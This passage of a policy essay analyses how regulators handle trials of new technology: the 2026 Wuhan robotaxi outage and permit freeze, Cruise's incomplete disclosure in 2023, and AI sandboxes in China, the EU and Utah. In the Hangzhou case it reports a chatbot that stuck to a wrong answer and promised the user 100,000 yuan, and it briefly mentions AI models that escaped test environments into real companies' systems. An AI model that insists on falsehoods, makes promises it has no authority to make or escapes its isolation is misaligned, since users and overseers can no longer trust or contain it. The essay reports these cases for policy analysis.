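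By 2016 China no longer had that option. Chen and colleagues think uncertainty over the new rules may have encouraged borrowers to default, in the hope that their platform would close before it could sue them. Closing the platforms did not end the risk. CreditEase stopped making new P2P loans in 2019 and steered wealthy customers into opaque investments with fixed returns. In May 2026 it suspended payments on an estimated 30 billion yuan of these investments (Caixin's *China’s CreditEase Freezes $4.4 Billion Wealth Products as Shadow Banking Risks Reemerge* (2026)), and in October Beijing police opened a criminal investigation (AsiaOne's *Chinese wealth manager CreditEase placed under criminal investigation* (2026)).

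Losses would have been smallest if regulators had stopped the lending before there was much evidence of failure. Suppose a regulator had discovered at the end of 2015 that the loans from 2014 were going bad. Those loans totaled $24 billion, but platforms had since lent another $98 billion, much of it probably no safer. If a trial quadruples in size before failures appear, four times as much is already at stake when regulators see the first warning.

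## Robotaxi trials in Wuhan and San Francisco

Chinese cities let robotaxis (self-driving taxis) onto their roads in stages, and a company needs permission at each stage. Regulators therefore had much more control over these trials than over P2P lending. The largest Chinese operator is Apollo Go, owned by the internet company Baidu. One evening in March 2026, about 100 of its cars stopped in traffic in a single city.

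### From road tests to paid rides

Draft rules from the industry bureau of the Chinese city of Xiamen set out three stages for self-driving cars (厦门市工信局, *厦门市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用、示范运营实施细则（2026年版）（征求意见稿）*, 2026). In road testing, a company tries its self-driving functions on streets the city has chosen. In a "demonstration application", the cars carry people or goods on a trial basis, and in a "demonstration operation" they do so as a transport business. Shanghai's draft revision of its rules adds a fourth stage, full commercial operation.

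The conditions vary by city. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide to these rules, a company in Jiangmen must complete a minimum amount of testing before it can charge passengers. It must also buy insurance, publish its fares, and employ at least one remote safety officer for every three vehicles to watch them from a control room. Shanghai normally requires one officer per car but can approve one for every three.

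Shanghai's final rules took effect on 30 October 2026, seven months after the Wuhan outage. They require operators to send staff to a stranded driverless car within 15 minutes, and to suspend operations and report immediately after certain serious crashes or other events. Other places require operators to report crashes or keep driving data. Crash reports miss many useful warnings, such as a car stopping for no reason on an empty road.

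As with land reform and the sale of small state firms, local trials were well under way before the central government began a national one. In November 2023 four ministries announced a national pilot for cars at Level 3, which drive themselves but may ask a person to take over, and Level 4, which need no person within set conditions. The law firm Han Kun (2023) noted that these cars had to have a safety officer in the driving seat. Baidu had been running taxis in Wuhan with nobody in that seat since August 2022.

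### The evening of 31 March

Wuhan's police received the first calls about stationary cars at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars had stopped in live traffic lanes, some on ring roads and bridges. The news site ifeng put the number at 80 to 100 in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), while Bloomberg reported more than 100.

Passengers had very different experiences. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026) describes one who saw a message promising that staff would arrive in five minutes, waited ten, and then pressed the SOS button. An agent answered within seconds, blamed a network fault, offered a refund and said the passenger could get out. Another passenger pressed the button several times, but the system ended the call each time, and the passenger had to ring customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered,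 according to a later ifeng report. A third was stuck on an elevated road, too frightened to get out, and later received a half-price voucher (王, *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*, 2026). Some people waited nearly two hours.

Passengers are likely to wait a long time when many cars fail together, even if the operator can rescue one car quickly. Suppose an operator has 20 roadside crews, and each needs 20 minutes to reach a stalled car and move it. If one car stalls, its passenger waits 20 minutes. If 100 stall at once, each crew has to move five cars, and the last passengers wait 100 minutes.

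The police said nobody was injured. The July ifeng article reports that several drivers ran into the back of stationary cars, and the South Korean newspaper ETNews (2026) also mentions reports of rear-end collisions. These accounts could both be true, since a slow collision may injure nobody, but the police have not published a count of collisions to check the reports against.

Apollo Go stopped taking orders across Wuhan the next day. On 2 April an official at the city's transport bureau said the authorities were investigating the root cause and would publish their findings.

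### The freeze and the restart

On 14 April, departments of three ministries (industry, public security and transport) met to discuss the trials. They told local authorities to inspect their trials in light of recent safety events, correct any problems and improve their emergency response. According to Internet Info Agency (2026), a motoring news service, the ministries also planned national, local and company-level checks of whether the technology was mature and safe. The official account in CGTN's *China urges orderly road testing of intelligent connected vehicles* (2026) does not mention a halt to permits.

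Citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, Bloomberg reported later that month that the government had stopped issuing new Level 4 permits to any company (published in The Star as *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*). Bloomberg also reported that companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new tests or enter new cities. According to The Standard, Reuters could not immediately verify this, and the ministries did not answer Reuters's questions.

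The freeze probably happened. In July, Bloomberg's sources said that the review had finished in late June and that some cities were gradually issuing permits again (*China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze*, The Star, 2026). One of the first permits went to Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen. But because the government never announced a freeze, it never said publicly what a company had to do to end one.

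Existing services elsewhere were less affected. Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide said their Chinese services were running normally. Baidu had resumed service in Shenzhen, Chongqing, Chengdu and Suzhou by late June, but not in Nanjing, Hefei and several other cities, according to 王.

By 3 August people could again hail Apollo Go cars in three of Wuhan's districts, all away from the busiest parts of the city. Service was patchy, and some users in one of the districts waited a long time without getting a car. 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) reports that in mid-November the city was still telling residents that Apollo Go was testing on roads in one development zone to prepare for a phased return of its commercial trial. It is therefore unclear whether the August rides were a restart of the commercial trial or part of the tests.

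### A lost link and a rule to stop

The cars most likely lost contact with Baidu's computers. Zhu Xichan, a professor of automotive engineering at Tongji University, thought that the communications network had very probably failed, and that every car in the affected area had then followed a safety rule to stop (Sina, 2026). This fits what the agent told the passenger about a network fault. Some news sites have since stated this cause as fact, but the police have only blamed a suspected system failure, and Baidu has not confirmed anything.

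Engineers call such a rule a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which is the safest thing a car can do when it can no longer drive normally. Stopping may well be the safest choice for a single car on a quiet street, but it is much more dangerous on an urban expressway, and when dozens of cars stop at once they block the road for ambulances too. Zhu thought the cars should have left the expressway, pulled over and told passengers to get out.

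Testing each car separately would not reveal how often many cars stop at once. Suppose 100 cars each have an unrelated fault that stops them for one hour in every 1,000. Usually no cars would be stopped, occasionally one or two would be, and ten would practically never be stopped at once. Now suppose all 100 also depend on a shared link that fails once in 10,000 hours. They will all stop together about once every 14 months, even though the link fails only a tenth as often as each car.

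Baidu's record before the outage provided much more evidence about how its cars behave around pedestrians and parked vans than about the link they share. The cars had covered more than 220 million kilometres with nobody at the wheel, by the company's count from May 2026. But 100 cars driving for an hour test the shared link for only one hour. China's policy pilots were similarly weak evidence about rare disasters. AI developers have the same problem, since millions of people may use one model through the same servers, and a faulty update can reach all of them within minutes.

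Two earlier incidents had given warning. In July 2024 several Apollo Go cars stopped on Wuhan's streets and held up traffic. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, and cars belonging to Waymo, Google's sister company, blocked roads and got in the way of emergency vehicles. Waymo had 800 to 1,000 cars there, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026). The San Francisco cars were affected by the loss of traffic lights rather than a network link, but in both cities one outside failure affected a whole fleet. After the San Francisco power cut, anyone running a robotaxi trial in China had three months to consider how their own cars would respond to such a failure.

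An inexpensive test could show where robotaxis stop when they lose their connection. An operator could take ten cars to a closed road at night and disconnect them. A city could require this test before a company expands from ten cars to a hundred, and again before it expands to a thousand. The test would also show how many calls the emergency line could handle at once.

### A national standard for coping alone

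China's industry ministry opened a first draft of a mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars to public comment on 12 February 2026, nearly seven weeks before the outage. The draft required a car to reach a minimal-risk condition after a system failure, such as a controlled slowdown or a safe roadside stop, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology closes consultation on safety requirements* (2026).

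Under the revised draft the ministry published in June, a Level 4 car must not rely on remote help to do the driving. If its connection is unstable or remote help fails, the car's own systems must choose and carry out a reasonable response, such as a safe stop. LexisNexis' *MIIT Seeks Comments on Intelligent and Connected Vehicle* (2026) lists specific technical requirements for Level 4 among the draft's additions, probably compared with the voluntary 2024 standard it replaces.

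The outage may have prompted some of these requirements, but the February draft may already have contained them. The ministry would have issued a standard anyway, and it has not said which clauses it added because of the Wuhan outage. The idea that a driverless car should cope without a connection is also fairly obvious.

The standard also requires manufacturers to write a safety case, a structured argument that the car is safe, with evidence for each claim. The car must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver. Outside organisations will test it on closed courses, on roads and in simulation, according to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). Testing one car at a time could still miss the problem in Wuhan, where each car's behaviour was defensible but the cars together blocked the roads.

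It will also be slow to take effect. The government approved the final version on 30 July 2026, and it applies to new models from 1 July 2027. Internet Info Agency reported in June that models with existing approval would have until 1 August 2028, 28 months after the outage. Cities can move faster, as Shanghai did with its 15-minute rule.

### What Baidu has not explained

FintecDaily reported that by early September, five months after the outage, neither Baidu nor the city of Wuhan had published the cause or said what Baidu had changed. 虎嗅网's late-November review of Apollo Go's business still described the event only as an abnormal stoppage of many cars.

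Regulators may know much more than the public, since they had months to question Baidu and would have been careless to let its cars return without an explanation. But a private explanation doesn't help a rival that uses a similar rule to stop cars in place, or a city considering its first trial. Both need to know whether the link failed, why there was no backup, and why some emergency calls didn't go through. ETNews made the related point that an industry matures partly by turning failures into better rules and designs.

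Secrecy may have hurt Baidu as well. False stories about the outage spread online, some from paid commenters, and Baidu went to the police. A detailed account of the cause would have made those stories easier to rebut.

On 18 August, Baidu updated the terms its passengers accept to warn that the technology was still in a testing stage and to list network faults, lost communications, hacking and power failures as known risks. Anyone who orders a ride accepts these risks voluntarily. The update is more candid than Baidu's public statements, but its purpose is to protect the company. It also does nothing for a driver who runs into a stationary robotaxi, since that driver never agreed to the terms.

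Chinese law may soon make the facts harder to withhold. In September the Supreme People's Court issued guidance that lets courts require manufacturers and operators to hand over true and complete driving records when needed to determine the cause of a crash. A draft revision of the road safety law would hold manufacturers responsible for traffic offences committed while a car drives itself, unless they can prove that the system was not involved. These measures apply after a crash or an offence, so a company might still be able to withhold its records if its cars block a road without a collision.

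### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing them into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet (6 metres).

When Cruise later recalled 950 cars, it explained that the software had misclassified the accident as a side collision, after which the car was supposed to clear the road. The San Francisco car should have stayed where it was, whereas the cars that stopped in Wuhan probably should have pulled over. No single rule would have been right for both, which is a reason to be wary of standards that simply require cars to stop or to pull over.

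Cruise's first public statements described the human driver and left out the dragging. The next day, its staff met officials from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state. The DMV said Cruise had shown it video only up to the car's first stop, and that the DMV had learned about the later movement from another government agency. The DMV received the full video ten days after the meeting. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video at the meeting.

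Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, published its report in January 2024. The firm found that Cruise staff had tried to play the full video to officials, but poor internet connections had probably kept some of them from seeing it clearly. The staff had decided to let the video "speak for itself" and did not mention the dragging aloud. More than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not find that the staff had set out to deceive them. As the client, Cruise had an interest in that last finding, but the rest of the report criticizes the company.

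Cruise's written report to the federal road safety agency was worse for the company, because it also left out the dragging and a bad internet connection could not explain the omission.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. It gave several grounds, including that the cars were an unreasonable risk to the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise soon stopped its driverless service across the country, and its chief executive resigned in November. The financial penalties came later:

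| Authority | Date | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 | Withholding information about the accident |
| Federal road safety agency | September 2024 | $1.5 million | Incomplete accident reports |
| US Justice Department | November 2024 | $500,000 | A false report meant to influence a federal investigation |

General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition. The accident and its aftermath probably contributed, since Cruise had lost more than a year of progress by then.

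### What each government rewarded

The penalties in the table total about $2.1 million, a small amount for a subsidiary of General Motors, and all were for what Cruise said or left out. Losing its permits cost Cruise far more. California showed other operators that hiding a failure could make it much more expensive.

The DMV also thought that Cruise's cars were unsafe, so it might have suspended them even if the company had described the dragging at the start of the first meeting. Suppose an operator expects a three-month suspension if it tells officials everything. If it says nothing, there is a 30% chance that they find out and suspend it for two years. Silence then carries an expected suspension of 7.2 months, so the operator should disclose. If the chance of discovery falls to 10%, the expected suspension for silence drops to 2.4 months, and the operator does better by keeping quiet.

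Discovery was likely in San Francisco. There was an injured person, a rescue crew and a second agency that knew about the dragging, so Cruise, like China's mine owners, did not control all the evidence. Failures that exist only in a company's own data need a shorter suspension for those who report them, or regular inspections of the data. (Laws on incidents at AI developers raise the same problem.)

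The whole city could see the outage in Wuhan, so Baidu could not hide it, though it could hide the reasons. Baidu lost its most important market for at least four months. This was a serious penalty, because the company had said in 2025 that each car's fares in Wuhan covered its direct running costs. But the permits returned nationally without a public explanation. By October Baidu's robotaxis had reached 30 cities worldwide, and driverless orders in Shenzhen had risen by about 170% in a quarter. An executive elsewhere would reasonably conclude that the government wanted Baidu to fix the cars but cared little whether anyone else learned how it had done so.

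After Waymo's cars blocked roads in San Francisco in December 2025, the city held a hearing at which the head of its emergency department complained that police and rescue workers were having to move the cars themselves. Waymo updated its software. The hearing gave the public an account of the damage, which the public in Wuhan did not get, but Gioino points out that the United States still had no federal safety law for driverless cars.

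### When every firm pays for one firm's failure

California suspended Cruise but let Waymo continue, whereas China stopped issuing new permits to any company, if Bloomberg's sources are right. Investors seem to have expected Baidu's rivals to suffer too. On the day of Bloomberg's report, Baidu's shares fell by as much as 3.9% and those of Pony AI and WeRide fell by around 2%, although other news may have contributed.

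There is a good argument for briefly stopping all companies from adding cars, as a precaution. If other companies' cars also stop in place when they lose their connection, the outage in Wuhan revealed a danger in all of them, and more cars would increase it. Such a pause is also fairly mild if existing services continue, as they did in this case.

A collective freeze gives companies a stake in each other's safety. They may warn each other about faults, share repairs or press for common standards. But they have less reason to tell the regulator. Suppose one company learns of a fault in a rival's cars that has a 20% chance of causing a public failure. A freeze would cost the company 10 million yuan in lost growth. If it reports the fault and the regulator freezes the industry, it loses 10 million. If it keeps quiet, it loses 2 million on average. Its best choice is to warn the rival privately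 and hope the rival fixes the fault.

When the regulator suspends only the company at fault, a competitor that reports it may gain customers. Competitors then have more reason to go to the regulator, but also more reason to exaggerate. They have less reason to warn the company privately, because that would help a rival.

So a freeze probably encourages companies to police one another in private and stay silent in public. Private policing is limited because robotaxi companies don't normally see each other's logs and would mostly notice problems on the street. What happened between the Chinese firms in the spring of 2026 is not public. Pony AI and WeRide responded to the news by stressing safety and saying that their services were normal, and WeRide also supported the authorities' efforts, but careful companies would say these things under either theory.

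A company that discovers its own fault is in an even more awkward position, because if its report could freeze new permits across the industry, it has to worry about angering its rivals as well as the regulator. Smaller companies would suffer most from such a freeze because they need new permits to grow, while a large company can keep earning from the cars it already has.

The government could keep the precaution and remove most of this pressure by publishing the conditions for ending a freeze. After Wuhan, it could have let each company resume expansion as soon as its cars passed a test with their connection cut. Companies with sound designs would have resumed after a few weeks, while any with Baidu's apparent problem would have had to fix it first. The government could also promise not to freeze the whole industry over a fault that a company reports before it causes harm, unless other companies'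 cars fail the same test.

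## AI sandboxes in China, the European Union and Utah

Robotaxi companies need a permit at each stage of a trial, but many other AI products fit no existing permit. Several governments have created regulatory sandboxes for them. The idea came from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which proposed a sandbox for financial technology in November 2015 and opened it to applicants the following May. *China's Scenario-based Innovation* (Stokols, 2026) describes the British sandbox as using only legal instruments, such as waivers, restricted licences and letters promising no enforcement action.

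Besides legal relief, Chinese cities often give companies things they need in order to learn, such as a stretch of road, data from several departments or a first order. Officials call this arrangement a "scenario". It speeds up learning, but a city that has lent its roads and bought the product will find it harder to admit that the trial failed.

National policy in China also favours leniency. The State Council's August 2025 opinion on spreading AI through the economy, known as "AI Plus", has a single clause calling for better systems for managing trial and error and fault tolerance in AI applications. The clause doesn't define which failures officials should tolerate, and local governments have decided this in very different ways.

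### One-person companies in Guangzhou

In Guangzhou, one-person companies enter the sandbox automatically, usually for a year, according to a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, reposted by 中金在线 as *打破AI沙盒监管的区域壁垒* (2026). Under the terms it describes, inspectors visit only to follow up a complaint or specific lead, or during a special inspection campaign, and the city does not penalise a company for its first offence.

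These terms suit someone who sells AI-generated logos from home. A routine inspection could cost that person a day's income and would rarely find anything worse than a missing form. But a company's size is a poor guide to how much harm its product can do, because one person can now use AI tools to build a chatbot that gives medical advice to thousands of people.

Relying on complaints also works much better for problems that customers notice. Customers will complain if they pay for a logo and receive nothing, but they probably won't complain if their medical history is sitting in an unprotected database, because they don't know about it.

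Guangzhou has been more selective in its wider effort to reduce inspections. In August 2026, 21 city departments listed 761 matters that would no longer require routine visits, according to *广州推行“无事不扰”双清单管理机制，已有45656户经营主体纳入“白名单”* (卢, 2026). They chose matters that had few complaints, low risk and minor consequences, and that officials could check remotely. The city also promised fewer visits to a whitelist of 45,656 businesses with good compliance records, and it removes any that have a safety accident or break the law. A new one-person company gets similar treatment from its first day, although it has no compliance record.

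The waiver for first offences probably rests on Article 33 of China's Administrative Penalty Law. Regulators impose no penalty under that article if a violation was minor, caused no harm and was promptly corrected. They may also waive the penalty for a first offence if the harm was slight and the violation was promptly corrected. In a notice, the national market regulator adds that officials should order the company to stop the violation, guide it to compensate consumers, and punish companies that refuse to change or reoffend. If Guangzhou keeps to these limits, a company whose chatbot seriously injures someone will not qualify for the waiver.

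None of these conditions rewards a company for reporting its own violations, and the waiver may even discourage it from doing so. The market regulator in Jingdezhen, another Chinese city, publishes its own list of forgivable offences, *景德镇市市场监督部门首违轻微违法行为免罚清单（3.0 版）*. For offences such as failing to update a business registration, the waiver applies the first time officials discover a violation, which may not be the first time the company committed one.

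Suppose two owners each break the same minor rule three times. One reports every violation, receives a waiver for the first and pays fines for the other two. The other reports none, and when an inspector finds the third, receives a waiver for it and pays nothing. Guangzhou may count offences differently, but a city could avoid this problem by not counting violations that companies report themselves.

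### Robot musicians in Yizhuang

Yizhuang, a development zone in Beijing, admits companies to its sandbox only after a review. The sandbox is open to companies in emerging industries whose permits are the responsibility of the zone's administration. The first permits it covers are for commercial performances by robots and digital characters, which had no clear path to approval under existing rules. On 11 June 2026 the zone issued a "digital artist card" to Yuri, an AI-generated pop idol with more than a million followers.

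In the process Beijing Daily describes, officials check the company's credit record, its ownership of the character, the stability of its technology, its ability to control risks, and the content that the underlying language model produces. The company then writes a trial plan and can start performing once reviewers approve it. Each robot or digital character must have a safety officer during the show. Companies must also keep data and report to officials in real time, according to Science and Technology Daily.

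In August the zone admitted three companies with seven robots, including a four-robot band that plays real instruments. The companies have registered 14 safety officers, two for each robot, according to an announcement carried by Xinhua. (Jiangmen, by contrast, requires one remote safety officer for every three robotaxis.) Officials can track the robots' locations, watch the shows through 16 cameras and receive automatic warnings when a machine behaves abnormally.

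The sandbox has given companies more certainty. Yuri's manager, Zhao Hanqing, told Beijing Daily that companies fear not knowing what the rules are more than they fear the rules themselves. A manager at one of the robot companies said that entering the sandbox had not lowered the requirements, and that the company now had fuller responsibility for safety. Both managers had just received a favour from the zone, so they had reason to speak well of it, but the number of safety officers supports their remarks.

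The rules for ending a trial are more troubling because they may discourage companies from reporting accidents. Officials stop a trial if they find a major hazard or if it cannot achieve its expected results. A company can apply for an ordinary performance licence if it has completed its tasks, achieved the expected results and had no safety accidents or compliance disputes. If a robot drummer swings an arm too far and bruises a technician, for example, the company may lose its chance of a licence by reporting the accident, even if it fixes the arm the same evening.

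A company would find it difficult to hide an accident at a concert, with a safety officer beside the stage and a camera above it. The same exit rule would be much riskier for software that handles loan applications, because only the company can see most of the errors. Yizhuang plans to extend the sandbox to robots in factories, shops and public services. Before doing so, it could change the rule so that a company fails for hiding an accident or not correcting the cause, but not merely for having one.

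### Chengdu tests the rules themselves

Chengdu's AI rules, which took effect on 1 September 2026, have 36 articles, mostly about helping the industry with computing power, data, funding and customers. They seem to be more a statement of policy than a sandbox, although Economic Daily compares them with the sandboxes in Guangzhou and Yizhuang. According to 红星新闻's *成都出台全国首个人工智能地方政府规章，9月1日起正式施行* (2026), the rules encourage "inclusive and prudent" supervision of new AI technologies, require ethics committees where the law provides for them, and call for stronger security in models, data and applications. That news report does not mention a trial period or specific penalty waivers.

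Chengdu is treating the rules themselves as a trial. An official at the city's economic and information technology bureau told Science and Technology Daily that the city chose government rules over a local law because they are easier to amend. After two years, the city can ask for the rules to be made into a local law. This is sensible for a fast-changing technology. But the official also said that the department in charge had led the drafting so that the rules would match the industry's needs. Someone outside that department should judge whether the rules worked, for the same reason that Shenzhen's 2006 law required independent assessments of major reforms.

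### One certificate for the whole country

A company that completes a trial in one Chinese city may have to start again in the next. The Economic Daily commentary calls for national rules for entering, running and leaving sandboxes. A certificate from one city would then be valid nationwide. This would save companies money and prevent disputes like the one over Shandong's farmed fish.

The commentary rightly puts common safety standards first in its list of proposals. If certificates were valid nationwide before cities agreed on minimum standards, companies would have a reason to apply wherever the checks were weakest. Local governments would also have a reason to weaken their checks because, as with P2P lending, most of the people at risk would live elsewhere.

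It also mixes two meanings of "sandbox", an isolated test environment and a regulatory pilot program. It begins with foreign AI models that escaped their test environments and entered real companies' systems, then turns to the question of why Chinese cities have different admission rules. The escapes were failures of technical isolation. A company could follow every rule in Yizhuang and still run its model on a badly isolated computer, so a regulator who cares about escapes has to inspect the isolation as well as the paperwork.

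### Article 57 of the EU's AI Act

Article 57 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, originally required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to extend the deadline by a year.

A company applies to a national authority and agrees on a plan for developing or testing an AI system for a limited time before it goes on the market. The plan may include tests in real conditions. The authority gives guidance and can suspend the trial if it finds a significant risk that the company cannot adequately reduce.

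A company that follows the plan, the conditions and, in good faith, the authority's guidance pays no administrative fines for breaches of the Act. Fines for breaking many of the Act's rules can otherwise reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The exemption extends to other laws only if the authorities responsible for them actively took part in the supervision and gave guidance. For now, the exemption protects companies from fewer fines than the drafters expected, because the May 2026 deal also postponed the main rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

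The company remains liable for damage to third parties. Suppose it is testing software that ranks job applicants, and the software rejects good candidates over 50. If the company tells the authority and changes the software as instructed, the authority will not fine it, but a rejected candidate can still sue.

The good-faith condition also gives the company a reason to disclose problems. An authority can only give useful guidance about a problem it knows about, and a company that conceals the age bias will struggle to argue later that it followed guidance in good faith. Concealment would clearly breach a plan that requires the company to report errors by age group every month, but if the plan requires only "relevant results", the company can argue that the bias did not seem relevant.

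At the end, the authority writes an exit report. The company can use it as evidence when seeking approval for the product, but the report is not itself an approval. It becomes public only if the company and the authority both agree. National authorities must also write annual reports on their sandboxes, including incidents and lessons learned, and publish them in full or in summary. A rival developer could therefore learn about the age bias without learning whose software had it. After the Wuhan outage, Baidu's rivals had no comparable public account of what went wrong.

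### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah's trial of an AI that prescribes acne treatments began on 5 October 2026. The system, from Nolla Health, can issue a new prescription without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. It can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Utah had already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions.

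Physicians supervise the system less closely as it treats more patients. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions after they are made. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

Suppose the AI makes a harmful choice for one patient in 200, such as a cream the patient is allergic to. The chance that the first 100 patients include no such case is about 61% (0.995^100), so a clean first stage would be weak evidence of safety. The chance that the 500 patients in both stages include none is only about 8%, so the second stage is a much better test. It also carries more risk, because the physician may see the mistake only after the patient has used the cream. With 400 patients in that stage, Utah should expect two such mistakes.

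The weekly sample would find errors more slowly. If the AI treats 1,000 patients a week and a physician checks 50 of them, about five patients a week will receive the wrong cream, but the physician will see one of these errors only about once a month. That is tolerable for a rash, but for a drug that can stop someone's heart, Utah would need a larger sample and far more than 500 patients under full review.

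Software updates could undermine this evidence. If Nolla replaced the underlying AI model after the 450th patient, nearly all the evidence would concern a system it no longer used. After any major update, the state could again require physicians to approve prescriptions in advance, perhaps for 50 patients. This would slow down improvements, but the delay would be reasonable for a company that can roll out an update to everyone in an afternoon.

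The trial probably operates under Utah's AI law of 2024, which created an office to negotiate such agreements with companies. An agreement can reduce fines, give the company time to correct a violation before it faces a penalty, and specify when it must compensate users. The company must immediately report incidents that harm consumers, breach their privacy or involve unauthorised use of data. It can also lose its place in the programme over an incident, which gives it a reason not to report one. The medical reviews reduce this problem, because the physicians see the prescriptions whether or not Nolla considers them mistakes.

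### Five schemes compared

| | Guangzhou | Yizhuang | Chengdu | European Union | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may enter** | One-person companies, automatically | Local companies that pass a review | No entry process; the rules cover the city's AI industry | Companies that agree a plan with a national authority | Companies that reach an agreement with the state |
| **What it relaxes** | Routine inspections and penalties for first offences | Performance rules that robots and digital characters do not fit | Nothing specific; the city encourages lenient supervision | Fines under the AI Act | For Nolla, the need to see a doctor |
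| **What officials learn** | Mainly what complaints and leads reveal | Live video, location and operating data | No special reports from trials | What the plan requires, then an exit report | Harmful incidents; physicians also review prescriptions |
| **Who pays for harm** | Ordinary liability law applies | Ordinary liability law applies | Ordinary liability law applies | The company remains liable | Ordinary liability law, plus any compensation in the agreement |
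| **How it ends** | Usually after a year | A licence, or early termination | The rules may become local law after two years | An exit report that helps with later approval | When the agreement expires or the state ends it |

Regulators' leniency does not match the amount of information they receive. Guangzhou is very lenient but collects little information, while Yizhuang collects a continuous stream of data from seven robots whose worst likely accident is an injured spectator. Each choice is defensible for the businesses involved, since 16 cameras would be too intrusive for a logo designer working at home. But if a city extended Guangzhou's terms to larger AI companies because small ones had caused no trouble, it would be relying on a year in which inspectors had mostly stayed away.

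Article 57 has the best terms as written, because a company must cooperate with the regulator to get the waiver and must still compensate the people it harms. Utah has the best way of finding mistakes. A European authority could combine the two by sending its own experts to review a sample of decisions during the trial.

### A chatbot that promised 100,000 yuan

In the Chinese schemes, compensation for victims depends mainly on ordinary liability law, which is demanding for someone harmed by AI. On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued a 24-provision opinion to guide lower courts. Judges take such opinions seriously, although this one is not new legislation. Under the opinion, a victim generally has to prove that the AI provider was at fault, unless an existing law sets a different rule.

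Zhao writes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, what risks it posed, what the provider did to prevent harm, and how well the parties could foresee and control the danger. The court explained that heavier liability could discourage innovation while the industry is young.

A case that the Hangzhou Internet Court decided in January 2026 shows how this works. In June 2025, a user asked a chatbot about university admissions. The chatbot gave the wrong address for a campus and insisted that it was right. It promised to pay 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong and told the user to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which the user did.

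The court dismissed the claim. An AI system has no legal standing and cannot make promises on a company's behalf, so nobody owed the user 100,000 yuan. The court also treated the chatbot as a service, so China's strict rules on defective products did not apply. The user had to show that the company had been careless, and a wrong answer alone did not prove that. Neither side appealed. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, says companies have so far won such cases when they could show that they had filters, clear warnings and reasonable technical safeguards.

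The result seems fair for a wrong address, which anyone can check on the university's website. Fault liability works less well when the victim cannot check the answer or was never a user. It also requires victims to prove what happened inside a company whose records they have never seen. The court's opinion eases this problem in copyright cases, where a developer that denies infringement may have to produce evidence about its training data.

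In a hypothetical example, a chatbot would cause 1 million yuan of harm a year, and a filter costing 200,000 yuan would prevent 600,000 yuan of it. A court would consider a company careless for not having the filter, so the company buys it under either liability rule. The remaining 400,000 yuan of harm falls on users under fault liability and on the company under no-fault liability. If the chatbot earns 300,000 yuan a year after the cost of the filter, the company will launch it only under fault liability.

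So fault liability encourages more launches, as the Supreme People's Court hopes. Some of those products will be worth the harm they cause, because users may gain much more from a chatbot than the company earns. But the rule also gives companies little reason to invent better precautions. A court is unlikely to blame a developer for omitting a safety test that no competitor performs, even if the test would have prevented the accident. This is a serious drawback for frontier AI, because many of the best precautions may not exist yet.

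Companies could end up keeping more records or fewer. An engineer's memo about a near miss can prove that the company foresaw a danger, which makes ignoring that danger look worse, but it helps the company if someone acted on it. For this reason, Liang advises companies to keep incident logs. A cautious lawyer at a company with many unfixed problems might advise differently.

European law is moving towards stricter liability. From 9 December 2026, new EU rules on defective products will explicitly cover software, so someone injured by a defective AI product will not have to prove carelessness. The rules may not apply to a system that is still in a sandbox, but a company preparing to sell its system will have them in mind.

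### Two views of Chinese leniency

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in a paper circulated in 2024, *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, that Chinese AI rules look strict but give the public little protection. Zhang thinks they mainly signal to companies and local officials that the government wants the industry to grow. This leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones, but the rules could fall so far behind the technology that small hazards grow into accidents or even disasters.

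The Supreme People's Court's opinion, which came later, fits this description well because the court chose fault liability partly to protect the industry. Guangzhou's automatic waivers fit it too.

In *Progressive AI regulation* (2026), Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, defends the Chinese approach. Zhang says that regulators act quickly when a technology causes a real problem, then build on what they have done. They issued rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in 2022, generative AI in 2023, labels for AI-generated content in 2025, and human-like chatbots in 2026. The chatbot rules address emotional dependence, which a comprehensive law written in 2021 would probably have missed, and give children and elderly people extra protection.

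China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, just nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rules are strict in some respects. Chinese regulators require many providers to register their algorithms and undergo security assessments, and Liang notes that courts are tough on illegal content but more relaxed about accuracy.

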